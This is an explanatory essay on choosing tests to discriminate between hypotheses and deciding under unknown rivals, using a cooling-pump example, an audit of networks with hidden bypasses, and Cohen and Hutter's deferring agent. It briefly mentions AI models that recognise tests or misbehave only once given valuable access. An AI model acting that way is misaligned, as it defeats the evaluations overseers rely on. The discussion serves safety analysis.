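Before the pump trial, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A quiet hour would lower it to 0.26 bits, while an overheat would raise it to 0.56 bits, because the odds would then be closer to even. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 0.28 bits, so the expected gain is 0.19 bits. Another hour under the present operating rule would gain nothing.

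*Optimal experimental design* (2024) applies Lindley's measure to the unknown parameters of a model. By that standard, another month of ordinary logging would look worthwhile because it would narrow the estimate of the 1%, even if it didn't help separate the rivals. To separate them, the engineer has to calculate the entropy over the hypotheses themselves, which *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) describes as the most common Bayesian criterion for this purpose.

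Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, wanted to choose among several mechanisms that theory had suggested. They started from the same expected drop in entropy, but it involved a difficult integral, so they replaced it with an upper bound:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ × [I(i, j) + I(j, i)], summed over all pairs of hypotheses.

Here I(i, j) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between hypotheses i and j for one test when i is true. For the trial hour, D is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.24 + 3.02) = 0.38 bits, twice the true expected gain.

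Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced T-optimality in 1975. As *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) explains, the experimenter holds one model fixed, adjusts the other to match it as closely as possible, and tests where the largest differences remain. In symbols, the experimenter looks for the set of tests with the largest value of

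T = min over θ of Σ w(x) × [f₁(x) − f₂(x, θ)]²,

where w(x) is the share of tests carried out under conditions x, f₁ is the fixed model's prediction, f₂ is the other model's, and θ stands for the numbers that the other model can adjust.

The adjustment matters in the pump example, where the pump-needed hypothesis is held fixed and the pump-irrelevant one can take any single risk for all hours. If every trial hour combines high load with the pump on low, setting that single risk to 60% makes the two hypotheses' predictions match, so T is zero. The best plan spends half the hours on that combination and half on ordinary conditions. No single risk then fits both halves, and the closest, 30.5%, is off by 29.5 percentage points in each. The engineer can skip the ordinary half because the log already contains 1,000 such hours.

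### When the criteria choose differently

Suppose the engineer could instead set the pump to low for one minute at high load and see whether a warning light comes on.

| | Full trial hour | One-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning or overheat if the pump is irrelevant | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chance if the pump is needed | 60% | 30% |
| Expected information gain | 0.19 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Box and Hill's D | 0.38 bits | 0.42 bits |
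| Squared difference in predictions | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Box and Hill's criterion favours the one-minute test because a warning would be 30,000 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. But the light has a 97% chance of staying off in that minute, which would do little to distinguish the hypotheses, so the full hour has the higher expected information gain. The squared difference between the predictions, which T-optimality uses when neither model has adjustable parameters, also favours the full hour.

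In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) find it strange that Box and Hill maximise an upper bound on the gain instead of a lower one. They also note that with only two hypotheses, Box and Hill's choice of test never depends on how probable each one is, because the factor p₁p₂ is the same for every test. They compare Box and Hill's rule with one by Herman Chernoff, which assumes that the leading hypothesis is true and picks the test that should do most to reject its alternatives. At the plant, Chernoff's rule would choose the full-hour test while the leading hypothesis was that the pump is irrelevant, but the one-minute test if the leading hypothesis became that the pump is needed.

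Meeter and colleagues tested Chernoff's rule and Box and Hill's rule on finding the one biased coin in a set. In one version with three coins, Chernoff's rule took 201 flips on average, Box and Hill's took 140, and a modified form of Chernoff's took 115. Using either rule mattered more than which one was used. In another version, the biased coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%, and both rules led to the same flips. With 12 coins, they took about 6,100 flips on average, compared with 24,200 for picking coins at random.

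T-optimality can also give different answers depending on which model the experimenter holds fixed. If the pump-irrelevant hypothesis is fixed and the pump-needed hypothesis has an adjustable risk for the untried combination, setting that risk to 1% makes their predictions match everywhere, so T is zero for every possible test. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) discusses a version that takes a weighted sum of T with each model fixed in turn, since it is often unclear which one to fix. The best test may also depend on the parameter values assumed for the fixed model, even when both models are linear. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) deals with this by averaging over plausible values or by guarding against the least favourable ones.

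With more than two hypotheses, the experimenter may have to choose between separating a few of them well and separating all of them a little. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four equally weighted models. Box and Hill's criterion selects a test for which the predictions form two widely separated pairs, while two newer criteria select one for which all four predictions differ. The pairs may be more useful for a decision about safety. If both models in one pair predict harm from the proposal and both in the other predict none, the engineer doesn't need to know which model within a pair is right.

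### When the guardrail forbids the test

All these criteria measure what a test could reveal but leave out the damage it could do. The trial hour is one hour of the manager's proposal, so it carries the same estimated risk, 6.9%. A guardrail that compares every action with the 5% limit would block the test, even though the test has a 93% chance of clearing the proposal.

This happens partly because the guardrail applies the same standard to one hour as to 300. If it evaluated whole plans, it could compare their average number of overheats over the next 300 high-load hours.

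| Plan | Expected overheats |
|---|---|
| Keep the pump on high | 3 |
| Switch to low permanently | 20.7 |
| Try low for one hour, and continue only if it is quiet | 10.1 |
| Switch to low, and return to high after the first overheat | 3.1 |

The plant can accept 15, so both cautious plans would pass. The last plan adds so few overheats because, if the pump is needed, the first overheat will probably come within an hour or two and end the trial. But if the pump is irrelevant, there is still a 95% chance of an overheat during the 300 hours, after which the plant would abandon a harmless change. The comparison assumes that the plant can recover from an overheat. If a single overheat could kill somebody, the 6.9% risk in the first hour would still be a good reason to refuse.

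### What a smaller test must share with the full action

A simulation avoids the physical risk, but one based on the pump-irrelevant hypothesis would only repeat that hypothesis's 1%. A simulation is more informative if it is built from other measurements. Suppose the engineer measures, with the pump on high, that the machinery gives off 50 kilowatts of heat at high load, and the manufacturer's tests show that the low setting removes at most 40. These figures favour the pump-needed hypothesis, and the engineer can get them without trying the proposal.

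The engineer could also shorten the trial. Suppose the extra 10 kilowatts would warm the machinery by about half a degree a minute, and the machinery overheats at 30 degrees above its normal temperature. If the pump is needed, a ten-minute trial would raise the temperature by about 5 degrees, which is easy to detect but well short of overheating.

A small test is informative about the full action only if it triggers the mechanism that the hypotheses disagree about. If heat output is proportional to load, a trial at 80% load would produce only 40 kilowatts, which the low setting can remove. Both hypotheses would predict no warming, so the result wouldn't change their odds. A ten-minute trial would also miss a fault that develops only after several hours.

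The test must also measure something linked to the harm. In CAST, for example, two drugs suppressed early heartbeats but raised the death rate. A test of an AI model has a similar weakness if the model recognises it as a test.

Another option is a shut-off, such as a thermostat that returns the pump to high when the temperature rises 10 degrees. If it prevented 95% of the overheats in a full trial hour, the risk under the pump-needed hypothesis would fall from 60% to 3%. The average risk would be at most 1.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average and one that uses the worst case would both allow the test.

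The engineer would then have to record whether the thermostat switched the pump to its high setting. If the engineer recorded only overheating, the two hypotheses would predict nearly the same result, and an hour without overheating would barely lower the probability that the pump is needed, from 10% to 9.8%. Relying on the thermostat also involves a prediction about untried conditions. The engineer can warm its sensor during a low-load hour to check that it switches the pump, but this doesn't show whether the high setting can cool machinery that is already too hot.

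### Testing until no disagreement remains

People who want to try many different actions need to know how many tests are enough. Khanzadeh and colleagues, who proved a limit on what a learner can guarantee without intervening, propose an algorithm called Interventional Separation Selection.

1. Start with every hypothesis that fits the data. These are the survivors.
2. Decide which interventions to permit, and give each a cost that reflects how far it departs from the present state. Set a maximum cost, called the radius.
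3. Find the cheapest permitted intervention within the radius for which two survivors predict different results.
4. Carry it out on the real system, and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no permitted intervention within the radius separates any two survivors.

If the true hypothesis was among the original candidates, then when the algorithm stops this way, every survivor agrees with it about every permitted intervention within the radius, including those that nobody carried out. The true hypothesis predicted every result correctly, so it is still among the survivors, and the survivors all agree with one another. We can check that the survivors agree without knowing which hypothesis is true. If no hypothesis survives, the true hypothesis was not among the candidates.

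In the yes-or-no version of the pump example, the log has two empty cells. For each one, the machinery either always overheats or never does, so four hypotheses fit. Suppose the engineer starts from a high-load hour with the pump on high and may change only the pump. One test with the pump on low eliminates two hypotheses. The other two still disagree about low-load hours with the pump on high, but no permitted intervention can produce such an hour, so the algorithm stops. If the engineer may also change the load, a second test leaves a single hypothesis.

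This example also shows that the algorithm's preferred test, the one that changes the least, needn't be safe. Here, that test is the manager's proposal itself. Anyone using the algorithm on a real plant would have to exclude dangerous interventions or give them a large penalty. The basic version also assumes that a test gives a definite answer, but one quiet hour can't eliminate the original pump-needed hypothesis, under which such an hour has a 40% chance.

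An engineer could instead choose tests by expected information gain, as long as the stopping rule stays the same. When results are certain, the gain is zero exactly when all the surviving hypotheses agree. The agreement must cover every survivor, so a guardrail that samples hypotheses could stop too early if its sample happens to agree. Khanzadeh and colleagues avoid sampling by expressing the whole set as constraints in an optimisation program. This can take a lot of computation, because deciding whether two hypotheses can be separated within a given cost is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

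### An audit of 18 networks

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks that read coloured digits, in the task where one digit points to another and ink colour normally matches size. Each network had a separate part for each digit, and each part reduced its input to a single number. The auditor had to work out how that number depended on the digit's shape and ink colour, using 3,000 images in which the ink colour always matched the size. The hypotheses left 69 quantities partly or wholly undetermined.

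The 18 networks came in three groups:

- The researchers trained nine in the usual way, with ink that matched size always, usually or half the time.
- They trained six to respond to known mixtures of shape and ink.
- They built the last three so that no hypothesis on the auditor's list described their inner workings.

The auditor could change a digit's ink or swap the digit for one of the other size. When the radius allowed ink changes of up to half the colour scale in total, the algorithm needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image for the first 15 networks, out of about 212 permitted ones. The average was 7.6 for networks trained with ink that always matched size and 21.1 for those trained with ink that matched half the time.

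The researchers then checked each certificate by carrying out every permitted intervention. The true hypothesis was on the list for 96% of the images. For those images they made 1,728 runs, with different radii and ways of choosing tests, and every certificate was correct to within the tolerance of 5 percentage points. The theorem implies this result, so the runs mainly confirm that the program worked. The certificates don't cover interventions beyond the radius, where the surviving hypotheses still allowed almost any outcome. For the other 4% of images, 12% of the certificates were void, meaning that a surviving hypothesis gave a wrong prediction within the radius.

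### When every candidate is wrong

The last three networks had a bypass that the auditor didn't know about. In every hypothesis on the auditor's list, the network used its number for the pointer digit to select which of the other digits to read. These networks computed that number too, but a separate part made the selection. The selection matched the number on every image in the log, so the hypotheses fitted perfectly.

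The certificates were correct as long as the auditor changed only the images, because one of the hypotheses still described how the network responded to such changes. They often failed in "white-box" audits, in which the auditor could also set the pointer's number directly inside the network. Every hypothesis predicted that setting this number could make the network read a different digit, but it had no effect. With the radius at 1, 97% of these audits ended in a void certificate.

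The algorithm had no reason to check what the pointer's number did, because all its hypotheses agreed about that. In a simpler version of the experiment with only red and green ink, it sometimes set the number to learn about a different digit. When the network's answer didn't change, the algorithm drew a false conclusion about that digit.

Methods that rank hypotheses against one another can fail in a similar way, because some hypothesis always ranks first. Olofsson and colleagues describe an alternative that compares each model's errors with the known measurement noise and discards any model that fits too badly, even if that leaves none. But this helps only if some test reveals the errors.

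### Why random tests can reveal a missing rival

To look for such errors, Khanzadeh and colleagues followed each white-box audit with up to 20 permitted interventions chosen at random from those not yet tried. At radius 1, these interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates. Random selection doesn't depend on where the hypotheses disagree, so it can pick an intervention for which they all make the same wrong prediction.

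It is easy to calculate how many random tests are enough. Suppose the survivors are wrong about a share ρ of the permitted interventions. The chance that n random tests all miss the error is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). To reduce this chance to β, the auditor needs

n = ln(1/β) / ρ

tests. If the survivors are wrong about 5% of interventions, 60 tests give 95% confidence of finding an error. If they are wrong about 1%, it takes 300. By the same reasoning, the 31% of void certificates that escaped 20 tests would correspond to an error rate of about 6%, if all the certificates had the same rate.

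Choosing every intervention at random, from the start of the audit, exposed the bypass in 97% of the white-box audits at radius 1. This took three times as much testing as the algorithm for those networks, and nearly 50 times as much for the 15 that the hypotheses could describe. Running the algorithm first and then a batch of random tests usually takes much less testing. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, suggest a more targeted approach, scoring possible experiments by how well they could detect a discrepancy between the model and reality. They demonstrate it on a model of an F-16 aircraft, among other examples, but it requires somebody to describe the possible discrepancies in advance.

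Suppose the plant's candidate set contains only versions of the pump-irrelevant hypothesis, with risks from 0.5% to 2%. If the engineer ignores differences of less than 5 percentage points, these hypotheses agree about every action. The algorithm would stop before running any tests, and its certificate would cover the manager's proposal. A test chosen at random from the four combinations of load and pump setting would be the proposal a quarter of the time. But if the plant had 1,000 possible actions and only one was harmful, 60 different tests chosen at random would include the harmful one only 6% of the time.

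Random tests also can show that an action is harmful only by carrying it out. This is harmless when the test changes an image, but at the plant, a guardrail would first have to approve each random action using the same hypotheses that the tests are meant to check.

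## Deciding while unknown rivals may remain

Suppose nobody at the plant has thought that the pump might matter. Under every hypothesis in the candidate set, the manager's proposal has about a 1% risk, and a search has found no rival that predicts harm. A trial long enough to rule out every kind of damage would cost more than the change could save. The manager still has to decide, and could act on the known hypotheses, add a margin for unknown ones, ask somebody who may know more, or make the change gradually.

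### Acting on the known hypotheses

The simplest course is to accept the 1% and approve the change. The statisticians Leonard Savage, George Barnard and Dennis Lindley argued about the reasoning behind this in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Lindley defended it on the grounds that a posterior is conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested, and said that if somebody proposes a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in".

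Savage gave the example of measuring the melting point of californium. The element might turn straight to gas or soften gradually like glass, in which case it would have no melting point. A scientist can still calculate the probability of each melting point on the assumption that there is one, without estimating how likely the other possibilities are. The manager could treat the 1% the same way. Doing so requires no invented figures, and anyone can check the 1% against the log.

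Barnard replied that we can use a conditional probability to decide what to bet only if we know that the condition is true. Another statistician, I. J. Good, suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false. The manager can't do that, because learning that the candidate set was incomplete won't undo an overheat. Lindley's new hypothesis may also come too late, since the damage could be the first sign that it is needed.

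Barnard also argued that probabilities based on different lists of hypotheses aren't comparable. This matters for a guardrail that applies one limit to every action. With a 5% limit, a 1% probability based on a single hypothesis would pass, and so would a 1% probability based on 50 hypotheses found by a thorough search, although the second deserves more trust. Acting on the known hypotheses is therefore most reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct.

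### Setting probability aside for "something else"

Savage's own answer was to complete the list with a catch-all, a hypothesis that "something else" is true. Let q be its probability and h the average hourly risk of overheating if it is true. The estimated risk of the proposal is then

(1 − q) × 0.01 + q × h,

which stays within the 5% limit only if

q ≤ 0.04 / (h − 0.01).

The manager can approve as long as q is at most 8.2% if h is 50%, or at most 4.0% if h is 100%. Savage thought the probability of "something else" was usually very small, and this calculation shows how small it has to be for a particular decision. The engineer needs only a reason to think q lies above or below the limit, not an exact value.

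Barnard pointed out that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Without that number, Bayes' rule can't update the probability of this catch-all hypothesis. When Lindley said he would reserve a probability ε for new hypotheses, Barnard answered that the letter suggests a small number, but the probability could be anything up to 1.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) builds on a 1970 proposal by the philosopher Abner Shimony that scientists should include a catch-all hypothesis but not give it a numerical prior. Scientists can judge how plausible a theory is by comparing it with others, but a catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above". It covers every way of assigning probabilities to the data that no known theory produces. Scientists would have to weight all of these to get a single likelihood, and there is no basis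 for the weights.

Their open-minded Bayesianism has two main versions. The "vocal" version uses symbols for the unknown numbers. With τ for the catch-all's prior and x(D) for its likelihood, its posterior is

τ × x(D) / [τ × x(D) + (1 − τ) × P(D | known hypotheses)].

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to allow for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the known hypotheses is true. The "vocal" version uses symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood. Nobody can then calculate the probability of a known hypothesis, but the unknowns cancel from the ratio between any two. The "silent" version leaves out the symbols and treats every probability as conditional on the known hypotheses, as Lindley did. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until somebody proposes a new hypothesis, then using the vocal version to give it a share of the catch-all's prior.

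They illustrate this with a food inspector who believes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If the two kinds of kitchen started out equally probable, the careless one is now about three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positives were very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. That hypothesis makes five positives certain, so with equal priors it is now 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen.

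Her surprising results made her look beyond her list. The pump log contains no such surprise, because a missing rival fits it as well as the favoured hypothesis does. This equal fit supplies one of the missing numbers, x(D). If the engineer limits the catch-all to missing rivals, x(D) is about the same as the likelihood of the known hypotheses, and the formula reduces to τ. But further logging under the present rule can't reduce q, for the same reason, so the engineer has to find both q and h somewhere else.

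A guardrail needs a value for q, because without one the estimated risk could be anything from 1% to h. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, give a second reason to fix a number. They show that an open-minded Bayesian may never settle on the true hypothesis, even after somebody has proposed it, because people can keep adding false hypotheses tailored to the data already collected. In their solution, new hypotheses share a limited stock of prior probability and get no credit for fitting old data. This wouldn't hurt the pump-needed hypothesis, since its fit to the log never gave it an advantage.

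### Taking q from past novel actions

One possible source for q is the plant's own history of trying new things.

1. List past changes that created a combination of circumstances and actions absent from the records at the time.
2. Keep those that every available hypothesis predicted would be safe.
3. Count how many broke the limit for a reason that nobody had proposed beforehand.
4. Divide this count by the number of changes kept in step 2 to estimate q. The average risk in the failed cases gives an estimate of h.

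Suppose 40 changes pass step 2 and two of them failed. Then q is 5%, and with h at 50% the estimated risk of the proposal is 3.5%, so it passes. But suppose eight of the 40 changes involved cooling equipment, and both failures were among them. If the engineer counts only those eight, q is 25% and the estimated risk is 13%. The engineer has to decide which group the proposal belongs to. This is called the reference class problem, and Wenmackers and Romeijn note that it arises whenever people take priors from base rates.

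A record of two failures in 40 is also too short to show whether q is below the 8.2% limit, because the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.6% to 17%. To be 95% confident that q is below 8.2%, the plant would need 36 similar changes without a failure. To be as confident that q is below 4.0%, it would need 73. The failure rates from medicine and software can't replace such a record, because they combine failures caused by missed explanations with those caused by chance and faulty analysis.

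The records may also overstate the plant's success rate. If a change wore out a bearing two years later and nobody made the connection, the change still counts as a success.

### Handing the decision to a supervisor

An agent can leave unprecedented actions to somebody else instead of trying to quantify the unknown. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent tries to collect rewards, and a supervisor, called a mentor, can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent does the following.

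1. Rank the hypotheses about the world by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. Find the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these hypotheses.
3. Draw one hypothesis about the world and one about how the supervisor behaves, each in proportion to its posterior, and calculate how much reward the supervisor would get if both were true.
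4. Hand over to the supervisor if that reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the plan.

In the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward as the supervisor would, and the probability that it hands over falls to zero. The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that is simple enough for a program to recognise. With probability at least

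1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior of the true hypothesis. The ratio c compares this with the prior of a twin hypothesis, which agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever.

The twin is a rival of the true hypothesis, and as long as the agent keeps the twin in the set, any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. At the plant, E could be an hour with the load high and the pump on low. Nobody would have to explain why that might be dangerous, or even list it as something to avoid.

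This protection requires a very large class of hypotheses that includes the truth and a twin for every event of concern. The agent must also calculate exact posteriors over the whole class, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is intractable. An agent that used only a sample of the hypotheses would probably miss the twins.

β must also be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period of supervised practice could make w large, but it can't change c, since both hypotheses fit whatever happens before E. If c is one in a million, then even with w close to 1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999995%. This resembles the condition on α in the bound that Bengio and colleagues prove for a guardrail.

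### What the supervisor has to know

The theorem allows for the supervisor to cause E, so it prevents a catastrophe only if we can trust the supervisor's own choices. A supervisor needs less knowledge to choose safely than to approve someone else's choices. A supervisor who runs the pump by habit will keep it on high at high load without knowing why. But when the manager asks permission to try the low setting, the supervisor has to recognise the danger. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that when a system relies on a human to step in, that person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never take those actions by accident themselves.

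To improve on the candidate set, the supervisor needs information that isn't in it, such as the manufacturer's cooling figures or the memory of an accident at another plant. Suppose q is 10%, and the supervisor refuses 70% of the proposals that an unknown rival would make harmful and 10% of the rest. After an approval, q falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 3.6%,

which is low enough to pass even with h at 100%. If the supervisor has read only the same log and refuses both kinds equally often, q stays at 10% and the approval is worth nothing.

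The agent or guardrail also needs the right trigger for asking. The predictor designed by Bengio and colleagues can withhold its answer when it predicts too much extra harm, which can activate a safe fallback. But a guardrail without the pump-needed hypothesis predicts very little extra harm. A count of similar past cases would be a better trigger here, because it would show that the log has none.

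### Small steps with a stopping rule

The manager can also make the change in stages and agree beforehand on what result would stop it. Suppose the machinery again gives off 50 kilowatts of heat at high load, the pump removes 60 on high and 40 on low, and nobody has measured any of this. If the operators switch straight to low, the machinery overheats in about an hour. If they reduce the cooling by 4 kilowatts a day, the pump still removes enough heat for the first two days. On the third day the cooling falls short by only 2 kilowatts, so they have about five hours to notice the temperature rising and turn the pump back up.

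This works without a rival hypothesis because the operators only have to notice that something is going wrong. A stopping rule based on overheats has the same advantage. For example, the plant could agree to try the low setting for 20 high-load hours but stop at the second overheat.

| True risk per hour | Chance that the rule stops the trial |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 60% | Over 99.99% |

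The rule will almost certainly catch a large risk, whatever its cause, and will rarely stop a harmless change. But it misses a 10% risk, which is twice the plant's limit, about four times in ten.

The manager should fix the rule in advance. Otherwise, someone who already believes the pump is irrelevant can put each new overheat down to bad luck, since the machinery overheats in 1% of hours anyway.

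Small steps offer much less protection against other kinds of harm:

- **Delayed harm.** If the extra warmth ruins a bearing after three months, a trial of 20 hours will pass. Each stage would have to last longer than the delay, and nobody knows the delay of a danger that nobody has thought of. If the stages are too short, the plant may have completed the change before the first bearing fails.
- **Threshold harm.** The gradual approach worked above because a small shortfall had a small, visible effect. A seal that holds perfectly at 79 degrees and bursts at 80 gives no such warning. Similarly, an AI model that misbehaves only when it has access to something valuable would pass every stage before that one.
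- **Irreversible harm.** A stopping rule prevents the next accident but not the first. A hospital can stop prescribing a drug, but this doesn't help a patient whom the drug has already killed.

### How the four options compare

The options suit different conditions, and a reviewer can combine them.

| Condition | Known hypotheses only | Catch-all | Supervisor | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
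| Harm is irreversible | Unsuitable, since nobody can correct a mistake | Usable with a stricter limit | Suitable if the supervisor has independent knowledge | Suitable only if a warning comes before the harm |
| Harm may be delayed | No protection | Protects if the records follow past changes for long enough | Protects if the supervisor has seen long-term effects | Protects only if each stage outlasts the delay |
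| Refusing is costly | Cheapest, because it approves most | May block useful changes if q or h is too high | Costly if the supervisor is slow or timid | Some of the benefit arrives early |
| Base rate is poor | Not needed, because it treats q as zero | Verdict is largely arbitrary | Not needed, but the supervisor's record matters | Not needed |

Small steps make sense for the pump if overheating would do little damage and show up within an hour. If overheating could kill somebody, someone who knows how much heat the pump removes should make the decision.

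### Whether caution forbids everything new

Critics of this kind of caution can object that a manager who took every rival hypothesis seriously would have no safe option. Cohen and Hutter's proof constructs a twin that predicts disaster from an untried action, and the grue-like hypothesis about the pump counts against even carrying on as before.

This objection is sound against a rule that forbids an action if any conceivable rival counts against it, but much weaker against a catch-all, which adds a finite amount to the action's estimated risk. With q at 5% and h at 50%, the pump proposal passes. The added risk for carrying on as before should normally be smaller, because the plant has already run for 300 high-load hours with the pump on high. Carrying on would be dangerous only if something changed, and past records can show how often a settled practice has suddenly gone wrong.

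The manager can also compare the added risk with the saving lost by refusing. The catch-all raises the hourly risk by q × (h − 0.01), or 2.45 percentage points here. If an overheat costs 20 times what the low setting saves in an hour, the extra risk costs about half the saving, and the change is worth making. If an overheat costs 100 times the hourly saving, the extra risk costs about two and a half times the saving. For a patient who will die without treatment, refusing a proposed treatment may be more dangerous than trying it.

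Cohen and Hutter reply that a pessimistic agent can still improve on its supervisor. In their example, the supervisor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however large β is. It improves by choosing better between two familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter also expect an agent with β at 99% to exploit many patterns that people overlook. But the safety guarantee may need a β far above 99%, and an agent that cautious might exploit very few of them.

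### A review record for one action

A reviewer can put the main points on one page. This example is for the pump proposal, before anyone has thought of the pump-needed hypothesis.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the action, and what is the limit? | Pump on low in high-load hours; at most a 5% risk of overheating per hour |
| How many past cases match it? | None in 1,000 hours |
| What do the candidate hypotheses predict? | Between 0.5% and 2% per hour |
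| Who or what searched for a rival, and could the search have found one? | Two engineers, working only from the log; nobody asked the operators or the manufacturer |
| Which tests would help, and why not run them? | A three-month trial would cover slow damage, but costs more than the change would save |
| How large can q be? | 8.2% if h is 50%; 4.0% if h is 100% |
| What do past novel actions suggest? | 2 failures in 40 changes of all kinds; 2 in 8 changes to cooling |
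| Who can approve it, and what do they know that the hypotheses leave out? | The maintenance chief, who has the manufacturer's cooling figures |
| Can the plant undo the harm, and how late could it appear? | An overheat, yes; bearing wear, no, and it might take months |
| What are the stages and the stopping rule? | Reduce cooling by 4 kilowatts a day; stop if the temperature rises 10 degrees or at the second overheat |
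| What is the decision, and when is the next review? | No permanent change yet; begin the stages only if the maintenance chief agrees; inspect the bearings after three months |
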